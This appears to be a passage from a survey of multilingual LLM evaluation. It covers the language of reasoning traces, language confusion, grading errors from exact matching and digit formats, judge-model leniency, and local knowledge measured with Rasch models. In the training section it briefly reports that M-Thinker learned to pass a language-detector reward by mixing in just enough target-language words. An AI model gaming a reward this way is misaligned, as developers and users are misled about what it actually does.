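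This is consistent with the finding that misreading causes most of the Swahili gap, because Kang and colleagues let the models reason in English. A model that must reason in Swahili needs to write it well for thousands of words, as well as read it. Weak writing probably involves more than missing vocabulary. A model that has seen few worked solutions in Swahili may know the words but have little practice checking a step or starting again in that language.

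Larger models can lose much less accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also tested models on a translated multiple-choice exam. Forcing raised the share of Swahili in the traces of a 70B Distilled-R1 model from 6% to 90%, and its accuracy in Swahili went from 63% to 62%. The same forcing lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 48% to 24% and the 7B Distilled-R1 model's from 21% to 4%, which is again far below guessing. The 70B model's result shows that a Swahili trace need not lower accuracy much, at least on exam questions, which usually take less working than competition mathematics.

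### Translation errors in English traces

A model that reasons in English about a Telugu question must first translate the question, and it can make mistakes in doing so. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning traces in English with traces in the question's language. On MGSM, reasoning in English usually produced more correct answers, with a larger advantage for languages with fewer resources. The advantage was much larger on GPQA.

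They then used GPT-4o-mini to identify how many of the remaining errors came from translation mistakes in the English traces of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. On MGSM, the share was 77% in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA, it ranged from 44% to 33%. These are shares of the wrong answers, so English traces could still be more accurate overall.

Saji and colleagues say the model would have avoided these errors by reasoning in the question's language. That is probably true of some, for instance where a word has no good English equivalent. But a model that mistranslates a Telugu word has often misinterpreted it, and would make the same mistake when reasoning in Telugu. The 77% is better evidence that misreading is common in low-resource languages than that reasoning in those languages would prevent it.

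The study also counted signs of careful work, such as setting sub-goals, checking results and abandoning a failed approach, and found more of them in QwQ-32B's English traces. This fits the idea that models have learned good reasoning habits mainly in English, although the count depends on GPT-4o-mini recognising a check in Telugu as reliably as in English.

### Moving the model towards English without asking

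Researchers have also tried to give models the benefit of English while keeping the question and the answer in another language. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, did this by editing the model's internal vectors. At each layer they averaged the vectors for problems in each language and found the directions along which the averages differed. They then subtracted the part of a vector h that lies along those directions:

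edited vector = h − λUUᵀh

The columns of U are the language directions, and λ sets how much of the language component to remove. The researchers removed it in the middle layers and restored it in the upper ones so that the model would still answer in the right language. Average MGSM accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten open models they tested. They concluded that reasoning and language are separable and that language-specific information interferes with reasoning.

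*Beyond Accuracy* later tested 37 versions of this kind of edit on Qwen2.5-7B. It also measured joint accuracy, the share of answers that are both correct and in the problem's language.

| Qwen2.5-7B on MGSM (%) | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
| Edit with the highest accuracy | 65.8 | 80.6 | 53.8 |
| Edit with the highest joint accuracy | 64.5 | 99.3 | 64.2 |

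The edit that most improved accuracy also moved about a fifth of the answers out of the required language. Twelve versions raised accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy, and the best of those was selected on the same problems used to measure its 1.6-point gain. The limit of 512 tokens per response may also explain some of the higher accuracy, since an answer that switches from Telugu to English is less likely to be cut off. These results do not directly overturn the earlier ones, because Zhao, Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit for each language and mostly kept the output language stable.

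The edit also removes only part of the model's information about language. After the subtraction, a newly trained classifier could still identify a problem's language from the vectors with more than 99.7% accuracy. This makes it harder to attribute the gain to the model reasoning independently of language.

A much simpler change improved accuracy by a similar amount. The researchers left each problem in its own language but replaced the eight worked examples and the cue that introduces the answer with English or Chinese versions. They tested four open models in nine languages, running one of the models with reasoning both on and off. For comparison, they also translated the problem itself.

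| Change in points from a fully native prompt | Accuracy, English examples | Joint accuracy, English examples | Accuracy, Chinese examples | Joint accuracy, Chinese examples | Accuracy, examples and problem in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 | −40.5 | +3.4 | −58.2 | +27.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | +1.9 | −65.2 | −1.7 | −63.2 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | +1.4 | −53.3 | +0.4 | −37.9 | +20.0 |
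| R1-Distill-7B | +1.1 | −6.7 | +2.6 | −9.5 | +32.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +6.5 | −55.7 | −0.3 | −52.8 | +25.9 |

English examples raised accuracy every time, and Chinese examples did so three times out of five, but joint accuracy always fell because the models answered in the language of the examples. A tester who counted only correct numbers might report a small improvement in Bengali reasoning even though the model had largely stopped writing Bengali. Translating the problem as well raised accuracy far more than switching the examples alone. GPT-3 showed the same pattern in 2022, which again suggests that reading the problem is the larger obstacle.

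For GLM-Z1, the researchers kept the English examples and added an explicit request to give the answer and explanation in the problem's language. In the first of two runs, the model kept 3.9 of the 6.5 points it had gained in accuracy, and 97% of its answers were in the right language. Joint accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for the native prompt; in the second run, it was 72.0%, compared with 73.8%. The instruction corrected the answer language, but there was no real gain over an ordinary native prompt across the two runs. With Chinese examples, joint accuracy stayed 11 to 16 points below the native prompt even with the instruction. This model can therefore use English examples and still answer in Bengali, but results from one model on school mathematics are weak evidence that the method works generally.

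### Training models to reason in other languages

Forcing a model to reason in the tested language makes it do something it has rarely practised. Several groups have tried training models to do so instead, and the language of the trace has been easy to change. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Models trained on a single language used it in 94.9% of their traces when prompted in that language. When prompted in a language not used in this training, they reasoned in the training language about half the time and in the prompt's language only 35% of the time. Training on several languages at once fixed this. Rewarding English traces instead partly made up for weak reasoning in the target language.

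Training a model to reason in the tested language can reduce its accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) added a reward of 1 whenever a language detector identified the reasoning trace as being in the prompt's language, and accuracy fell, especially in low-resource languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports a smaller loss for Japanese, where a model trained to reason in Japanese performed about as well as English-reasoning models on most tests but worse on several.

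Models can also learn to pass the language detector without reasoning fully in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, a model trained with rewards for both the language and the quality of its traces. Its traces often mixed in Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass. High matching rates from automatic detectors should therefore be read as upper estimates of how much of the reasoning a user could follow.

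The most informative comparison is in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026). Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues trained two versions of Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, on the same material. One version learned to reason in English, and the other learned to reason in the language of the prompt from English reasoning traces machine-translated into 44 languages. They also tested Qwen3.5-4B with and without forcing it to reason in the prompt's language.

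| Average score outside English (%) | Tiny Aya, English traces | Tiny Aya, traces in prompt's language | Qwen3.5-4B, unforced | Qwen3.5-4B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 39.8 | 27.6 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 67.7 |
| Following detailed instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 72.3 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
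| Questions about local culture | 42.6 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

Outside mathematics, the trained model lost at most 3 points when it reasoned in the prompt's language instead of English, and more than 93% of its traces were in that language on every test. Qwen lost 12 points on open-ended writing when forced to do the same, and many of its traces there fell into repetition. Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that forcing is no substitute for training. Their mathematics results support this less well, because the trained model lost 40% of its starting PolyMath score and the forced one lost 31%.

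In those PolyMath results, the version of Tiny Aya that reasons in English scored 17.3% on English problems and averaged 18.6% in the other languages. The version that reasons in the prompt's language scored 16.9% in English and averaged 11.1% in the others. Both started from the same base model, so the second version's lower scores outside English came from having to reason in those languages. More training might close the gap, since the model saw fewer than 5,000 translated traces for most languages and well over a million English ones.

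### What a readable trace is worth

If the aim is to find out which problems a model can solve, requiring a Telugu trace adds a largely irrelevant obstacle. But people who build models to reason in Telugu or Greek usually want users to be able to read the reasoning. Qi, Chen and colleagues argue that users can check a model's working, and so decide whether to trust it, only if they can read it. Mofakhami and colleagues add that this matters most in fields such as medicine. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* goes furthest, treating the trace as the product and an English trace as a defect for Greek users.

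The argument depends on the trace affecting the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this by changing a number in the last sentence of a trace and checking whether the model repeated the error in its answer. The 70B Distilled-R1 model gave the false number for 53% of the Swahili problems and 24% of the English ones. Qwen3-32B did so for only 4% and 2%, perhaps because it had seen the MGSM problems in training and already knew the answers. A Swahili speaker who spots a mistake at the end of a trace therefore has good reason to doubt the Distilled-R1 model's answer, but little reason to doubt Qwen's.

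It is also unclear how much users benefit from readable traces. Qi, Chen and colleagues note that they assumed such traces increase trust and did not test this with users. Still, a clinic whose staff must be able to check a model's working in their own language needs to know how well the model performs when it reasons in that language. For Tiny Aya on hard mathematics, that score would be 11.1%. A developer who wants to know how many of the same problems the model can solve when it may reason in English would need the 18.6% score instead.

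## Correct answers that graders count as wrong

Whatever language a model reasons in, its final answer must be in a form the grader accepts. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a collection of automatically generated puzzles in several languages, reports that Qwen3 models solved German puzzles but left answers such as "green" in English when the puzzle required *grün*, so the grading program marked them wrong.

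### Three levels of language confusion

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of language confusion. A model asked a question in Arabic may reply entirely in English (response level), write some lines in Arabic and others in English (line level), or insert single English words into Arabic sentences (word level). To measure this, the paper introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which has 7,100 prompts covering 15 fairly well-resourced languages. Some prompts are in the language the model should answer in, while others are in English and ask for an answer in another language.

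A program splits each response at its line breaks and identifies the language of every line longer than four words. It then looks for stray words, which means English dictionary words in languages with a non-Latin script and characters from other scripts in languages with the Latin one. The two main measures are

line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the required language ÷ all responses

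word-level pass rate = responses with no wrong line and no stray word ÷ responses with no wrong line

The word-level rate excludes responses that fail the line-level check, so it can be high even for a model that rarely uses the right language. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its line-level rate is 1% and its word-level rate is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower rate and is about 2% in this example.

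The 2024 results varied widely between developers:

| Line-level pass rate (%) | Prompt in the required language | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 answered none of the Korean prompts fully in Korean, while Llama 3.1, released a few months later, answered all of them in Korean. By then, the best models mostly answered in the right language when users simply wrote in their own, but they still had trouble when an English prompt was long and complicated. GPT-4o's pass rate on the hardest set of these English prompts was 82.1%.

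Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that a single word or phrase could answer, because language detectors are unreliable on short texts. The pass rates are therefore a poor guide to short-answer tests like the one that required *grün*.

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that language confusion is a more fundamental measure than task performance, because a response is little use to someone who can't read it. But the share of responses in the right language doesn't measure whether they are correct. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found that BLOOM-7.1B used the right language in 98.3% of its responses on the reading test XQuAD but scored only 4.2 out of 100 for their content.

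### Three numbers from one set of answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers on a test that requires answers in Telugu. Sixty are correct in content, and 45 of those 60 are in Telugu.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | How often does the model find the right answer, in any language? |
| Joint accuracy | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% | How often does someone who reads only Telugu get a right answer? |
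| Share of correct answers lost to language choice | (60 − 45) ÷ 60 | 25% | How much of what the model got right is in the wrong language? |

None of these numbers shows whether the model could have written the other 15 answers in Telugu.

Joint accuracy also can't be calculated from separate averages for content and language. If 60 of the 100 answers are correct and 80 are in Telugu, joint accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Multiplying the two averages gives 48%, which is wrong here. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore checks both the content and the language of each response. It counts a response as a failure if the detector can't identify its language, which makes its joint accuracy slightly too low.

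Papers often don't make clear which of these quantities their scores measure. Yeom and colleagues measured content accuracy, since their judge ignored the language of an answer. Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured joint accuracy in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, a test of 3,471 questions about India, by telling their judge to mark answers in the wrong language incorrect. The same answers from the invented model would score 60% under the first rule and 45% under the second.

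Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B exam questions in six languages, first with instructions in the question's language and then with instructions in English. With English instructions, content accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%, but the share of responses in the right language fell from 45.2% to 8.4%. At most 8.4% of those responses could therefore have been both correct and in the right language.

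A strict language rule can also create failures that few users would notice. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, tested 20 models with every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the response. A response succeeded only if its meaning, language and format were all right. The language of the response affected success much more than the language of the instruction or source text. All three languages are well resourced, so weak writing is unlikely to explain most of this effect. The language rule was strict enough to fail a Chinese response containing "Room 327", although one containing "327" passed.

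In some tests, wrong-language answers explain little of the shortfall. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) covers questions about text in images. Across three models, only 9 to 15% of the failed answers in Thai and under 3% of those in Hindi were mainly in the wrong script. Most of the others were in the right script but gave the wrong answer, so accepting answers in any language would have recovered very little. Supplying the text directly instead of in an image recovered most of the shortfall.

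### Why models switch language

Much language confusion comes from how developers train models to follow instructions. Before that training, Llama 2 70B gave 98.5% of its responses in the right language across six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Afterwards, the figure was 6.0%. The model could evidently write in these languages, but training largely in English had taught it to reply in English. Marchisio and colleagues reproduced the effect with an untuned version of Cohere's Command R. Instruction training in English alone lowered its line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%. When a tenth of the training examples were in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

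They also examined nine confusion points, the places where the first token in an unwanted language appears. A model normally picks each token at random from a small pool of likely candidates. At the confusion points, the pool held 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, so the model was less certain than usual about what to write. Making the choice less random reduced the number of stray English words.

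Making sampling less random only partly prevents responses in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that a wrong-language token was Qwen3-8B's first choice at 56.7% of confusion points. A token in the right language was among the top three at 99.3% of them, so the paper's method blocks tokens from unwanted languages as the model writes. This corrects the language of the response but not necessarily its content, because the highest-ranked remaining token may begin a wrong answer.

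A single token can determine the language of the rest of a response. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) replaced the token at the confusion point in Llama 3 8B with the one that a multilingually trained version of the model would have written, which raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. Using the tuned lens to read the model's layers, they found that words in the required language overtook English in the last few layers when responses were successful, but not when they were confused. This resembles the late failure that Bafna and colleagues found in word translation, except that here the model often had the words but failed to switch to them.

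Small changes to a model can reduce language confusion. Nie and colleagues did so by editing 100 neurons. Tamo and colleagues retrained only the final layers of Qwen3-32B and BLOOM, 3 to 5% of their parameters, and both models then used the right language more than 98% of the time without losing accuracy. *TLPO* (2026) adjusts individual tokens, because teaching a model to reject whole mixed-language responses may also teach it to avoid the valid content in them.

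If such a small change gets the model to answer in the required language without losing accuracy, the model must already have been able to write most of those answers in that language. However, Tamo and colleagues tested only English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If a model doesn't know the Yorùbá word for something, forcing it to write in Yorùbá would turn a correct English answer into a wrong Yorùbá one.

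### Right answers that don't match the reference

Graders that require an exact match with a reference answer can reject correct answers even when they are in the required language. Many languages build grammar into words. In Hebrew, for example, "house" and "in the house" are single words that differ by one letter. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading test, therefore uses a measure that gives similar scores to a word and its inflected forms. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) rejects exact matching because Turkish words also change form and because numbers and dates have several accepted formats. Instead, it sets a separate grading rule for each type of answer.

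Words carried over from another script often have several spellings. One question in the test by Jain and colleagues asks which weapon Shivaji, a 17th-century Maratha king, used against Afzal Khan. The reference answer is *Waghnakh*, so exact matching rejects *Vagh Nakh*. On the English version of the questions, exact matching gave all six models scores 17 to 25 points lower than a judge model did. The difference depended on the subject:

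| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English questions (%) | Judge model | Exact match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 89.7 | 85.6 | 4.1 |
| Sports | 81.0 | 64.5 | 16.5 |
| History | 95.3 | 66.5 | 28.8 |
| Culture | 75.7 | 43.8 | 31.9 |

Many of the law answers are dates, and many of the culture answers are Indian words. All of these questions are in English, so the figures don't show how much exact matching adds to the gap between languages. Exact matching widens that gap only if it rejects more right answers in the tested language than in English. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) gives some evidence that it does. A judge model re-examined the answers that exact matching had rejected on a set of questions about images, and average scores rose by about 4% in English and about 12% in Hindi. Some of the extra Hindi credit may be wrong, since judge models can give too much credit in Hindi.

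Graders can count a correct number as wrong because it is written in digits they don't expect. In *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test on Bengali land records, the prompt and the reference answers use Bengali digits, but GPT-4o Mini wrote Western ones for 97 of 107 documents. Exact matching counted these values as wrong whether or not the model had read them correctly. On the mathematics test MGSM, Gemma 3 lost points because it answered Bengali problems in Bengali digits and the grading program expected Western ones.

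The same program had trouble with French. It deleted commas, read every full stop as a decimal point and dropped any zeros at the end of a decimal. A French answer of 2.000, meaning two thousand, became 2. The Google researchers behind *Mind the Gap... or Not?* wrote a better program, then also corrected the faulty questions:

| Accuracy on MGSM (%) | Original grading | Better grading | Better grading, corrected questions |
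|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Swahili | 86.4 | 86.4 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |

Gemma originally scored 53.2 points lower in Bengali than in English, and grading errors accounted for 41.2 of those points. A researcher who saw only the original Bengali score of 45.2% might have concluded that Gemma couldn't reason in Bengali. But the better grading program didn't change Gemma's Swahili score at all. These grading errors depend on how people write numbers in a language, not on how much training text the language has, so they don't explain every low score in a low-resource language.

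More careful answer extraction prevents some grading errors. Enevoldsen and colleagues' program converts local digits and interprets commas and full stops according to each language's conventions, but it still misses numbers written as words.

Looser matching creates its own errors. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test, counts a word as an inflected form of the answer if a spelling-similarity score reaches 75 out of 100. By that rule, "mouse" would pass as a form of "house". But the test records exact, inflected, partial and synonym matches separately, so readers can see how much of a score depends on each. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, reduces words to their base forms and removes accents, but does not match answers by meaning. If people in a country eat croissants for breakfast, matching by meaning could wrongly accept "cake".

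### Answers cut short and answers withheld

The token limit that cut off most of the Telugu responses in *Beyond Accuracy* left room for much less text in Telugu than in English. If a model needs 1.3 tokens for an average English word and 5 for a Telugu one, a limit of 512 tokens allows about 390 words of English but only about 100 of Telugu. Those 100 words may not be enough to reach the answer.

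A limit on response length can also make a model look better. Marchisio and colleagues capped responses at 100 tokens and checked them for words in the wrong language. A model that splits text into more tokens writes less before reaching the cap, so it has fewer chances to use a word from the wrong language.

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* compares several ways to score responses that end without a readable answer. When the researchers counted only responses with a readable answer, seven of the eight models still lost more accuracy in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones, but the difference was never more than 4.5 points. This method could exclude more of the questions a model can't solve, because the model may be more likely to ramble or run out of space on them.

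A model may also decline to answer. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on news events in 22 countries, in English and, where it was different, in the country's own language. For 10 of 16 countries, the language changed average accuracy by less than 3%. Accuracy dropped by far the most in Amharic and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. Qwen2-72B, a 2024 model, lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it refused to answer more often.

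A refusal and a wrong answer are different failures, but both score zero. A model that refuses may lack the fact, or it may have it but be less confident in that language. For a user, a refusal is often better than a confident mistake. The prompt's wording can affect how often models refuse. Jain and colleagues told their models to leave an answer blank if they didn't know it, which could lower scores more in languages where a model is less confident. The Qwen2 result concerns one old model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

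### When another language model does the grading

Judge models avoid many of these problems because they can accept an unfamiliar spelling or a synonym. But a judge must also be able to read the tested language. For this reason, *LoraxBench* (2025), which covers 20 languages of Indonesia, questions whether judge models are reliable enough in low-resource languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) gave a judge the same items in different languages and found that agreement between its verdicts ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 across six tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

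Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the judge gave it a middling mark or failed to give a usable verdict. These cases were most common when the requested language was Hindi, so this policy may have counted some correct Hindi answers as wrong.

The direction of a judge's bias seems to depend on its task. Judges that compare two answers usually prefer the English one, and in *Fairness or Fluency?* they did so most consistently when the question was also in English. One exception was M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual grading, which almost always favoured the answer in the question's language when that language was not English. The language of the answers generally affected the judges' accuracy more than the language of the question did.

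In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had judges score professional human translations of the same responses in 23 languages, one at a time. Responses in languages with less available text received higher scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most generously marked languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, scored up to half a point more than French or Italian. The pattern was stronger in reward models, which developers use to score responses during training. When the researchers accepted every response above a single cutoff, the share accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

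In one case, a reward model scored two responses to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", one that challenged the premise and one that accepted it. In both English and Ukrainian, the model correctly ranked the response that challenged the premise higher. But it gave the poorer response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same cutoff rejected it in English and accepted it in Ukrainian. Developers often validate judges by checking whether they correctly rank two responses in the same language. That check would not detect a judge that adds the same bonus to every Ukrainian response.

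Judges prefer English in one study and mark it down in the other, even though M-Prometheus-14B and Aya-Expanse-32B took part in both. This is probably because uncertainty affects the two tasks differently. When a judge compares two answers, it may choose the English one because that answer is easier to verify. When it reads a Hindi answer alone, it may miss faults it would have noticed in English and give a higher mark. Zhou and colleagues found that judges and reward models were more generous in languages where they were less certain, though uncertainty didn't explain the whole effect. Neither study ran both tasks on the same answers, so this explanation remains untested. *Fairness or Fluency?* also cites earlier studies in which judges gave single answers lower marks in low-resource languages, so generosity can't be assumed for every judge.

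A judge that overlooks mistakes makes a model look more able than it is, whereas the other grading errors, such as an exact-match program rejecting *Vagh Nakh*, make it look less able. The invented model A wrote 43 correct answers out of 100 in language L, and its grader credited 41 of them. If a lenient judge credited those 41 and also 14 of the 57 wrong answers, the score would be 55. The gap with English would shrink from 39 points to 25, although the model would read and write L no better than before.

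This makes some surprisingly good results hard to interpret. In the test by Jain and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi and 62.2% in English. It may know more about India when asked in Hindi, or the judge, a smaller Gemma model, may have been lenient. The judge can't have been overwhelmingly lenient, because Sarvam 30B, an Indian model, scored 10 points lower in Hindi than in English under the same judge. The exact-match scores can't show which explanation is right because they cover only the English version. Jain and colleagues say people still need to check the judge's verdicts.

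Zhou and colleagues adjusted the scores for each language, which reduced the difference in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Some of the remaining difference comes from particular responses that gain or lose more in one language than in another, which a single adjustment per language cannot correct.

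## When English is the wrong measure of what a model knows

Misread questions, weak writing and grading errors all make a model score lower in another language than in English. Treating the whole difference as a loss assumes that the English score shows what the model can do. This in turn assumes that a model's ability doesn't depend on the language of the question, that testing in English reveals all of that ability, and that each question means the same thing in every language. These assumptions are most plausible for mathematics and least plausible for questions about local life.

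### Facts that a model can reach in only one language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) tested whether models' knowledge carries over between languages. They wrote questions about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, then translated the questions into the other 11. Even leading models that answered well in the article's language struggled in the others.

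*BertaQA* (2024) tests models on the same questions in Basque and English. Most models did worse in Basque, but a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Basque answered local questions better in Basque and global questions better in English. Testing this model in only one language would have missed some of what it knew.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, estimated how much the facts a model knows in English overlap with those it knows in another language. Native speakers wrote 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages, and human translators translated the non-English ones into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher in the original language than in English, and GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher. Of the questions Gemini got right in at least one of the two languages, it got 46% right in both. By a rough calculation from these averages, it could answer about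 43% of the questions in at least one of the two languages, but 28% in English. Some of the difference is probably luck, since rewording a question in English can also change whether a model gets it right.

Grading can also make the English score wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the questions written in English, because it phrased its English answers in ways the grading program couldn't read. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their comparisons between languages. Otherwise it would have seemed to know less in English than in other languages, where it scored 24 points higher.

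### What an English translation can leave out

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on everyday situations that require local knowledge, with 2,610 questions in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 36.40% when GPT-4o had translated them into English. The researchers suggest that the original language carries cultural context that translation weakens.

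This is likely because annotators left explicit hints out of the test questions, so a model often has to infer the country from the wording. One question, in Chinese, requires the model to work out which late-August festival is meant and which flowers suit it. In English, the same question may give no sign that it is about China. If so, the translation has removed information needed for the answer, and the lower score doesn't show that the model knows less in English.

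Web search may also have contributed. Without it, Gemini scored 37.89% on the original questions, close to its score on the English versions with search. An English prompt may have led the model to less useful pages, but Lin and colleagues compared the two languages only in this one setting.

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for questions that name the country, so a missing country name can't explain them. Eight models answered questions about everyday life, such as common children's snacks in Spain. The models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia. On questions about Iran, they scored about a point lower in Persian. The models had to write short answers, and a local snack may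 have no agreed English name, so grading could account for some of the local languages' advantage.

In tests for people, a question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) cites a 1999 study that traced such differences in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity. The 2026 paper notes that researchers have rarely checked language model tests for the same problem.

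### Separating language skill from access to local knowledge

A model may read English better but recall a local fact more easily in the local language. An ordinary score combines these opposing effects. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by testing about 80 models in 13 languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The neutral set, from Global-MMLU, requires no local knowledge. The local set, mostly from regional exams, covers subjects such as a country's history, laws and customs. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

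The researchers couldn't compare raw scores between the sets because one might be harder. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages. For each local language, a model has four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language. The researchers then calculated

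GlobalGap = θ(neutral, local language) − θ(neutral, English)

LocalGap = θ(local, local language) − θ(local, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap is meant to measure general skill in the language. Subtracting it from LocalGap should leave any extra advantage that the local language gives on local facts. The averages, for languages grouped from least to most text, were:

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
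|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Suppose a model gets 70% of some neutral questions right in English. A GlobalGap of −1.22 means it would get about 41% right in Telugu. If it also gets 70% of some local questions right in English, a LocalGap of −0.27 means it would get about 64% of those right in Telugu. English is still ahead on local questions, but by much less than we would expect from the model's weaker Telugu.

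In the main results, every model scored higher on the neutral questions in English than in any of the 13 local languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater skill in English, and the lead was smaller for languages with more text. KnowledgeGap showed an advantage for the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. In most languages, weaker language skill outweighed or roughly cancelled this advantage, so the researchers call it masked.

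Sometimes the advantage was large enough to show without any subtraction. The average LocalGap was +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, and it was positive in most languages for the four commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training also mattered. Models from the United Arab Emirates had an average LocalGap of +0.82 in Arabic, compared with −0.12 for the other models. Five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic did better on local questions in that language than in English, but did better on neutral questions in English.

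### Why the hidden advantage may be smaller

The two sets of questions started in different languages. The neutral questions were originally in English, and translators put them into the local languages. The local questions went the other way, with Claude Sonnet 4 translating them into English. If translation makes a question harder, this lowers the local-language score on the neutral set and the English score on the local set. Both effects increase KnowledgeGap:

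measured KnowledgeGap = real advantage + loss from translating neutral questions + loss from translating local questions

Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, and the researchers kept only those rated good, which should make the last term small. But familiarity could have a similar effect, because many of the questions have been public for years and a model is more likely to have seen them in training in their original language.

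The Rasch formula also doesn't account for guessing, so a floor effect can distort the comparison. If the local questions are harder, a model's weak Telugu appears to lower its scores on them less, which makes KnowledgeGap look larger. A floor effect can't explain why some models scored higher in Chinese than in English, so those results are stronger evidence than the 98% figure.

A newer test avoids the mismatch in translation. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. Neutral and local questions therefore went through the same kind of translation, and the prompt named the country in both versions. The table gives the original-language score minus the English score, so a positive number means the model did better in the original language.

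| Difference in points | Neutral questions | Widely documented local facts | Facts recorded mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.3 | −19.2 | −5.9 |

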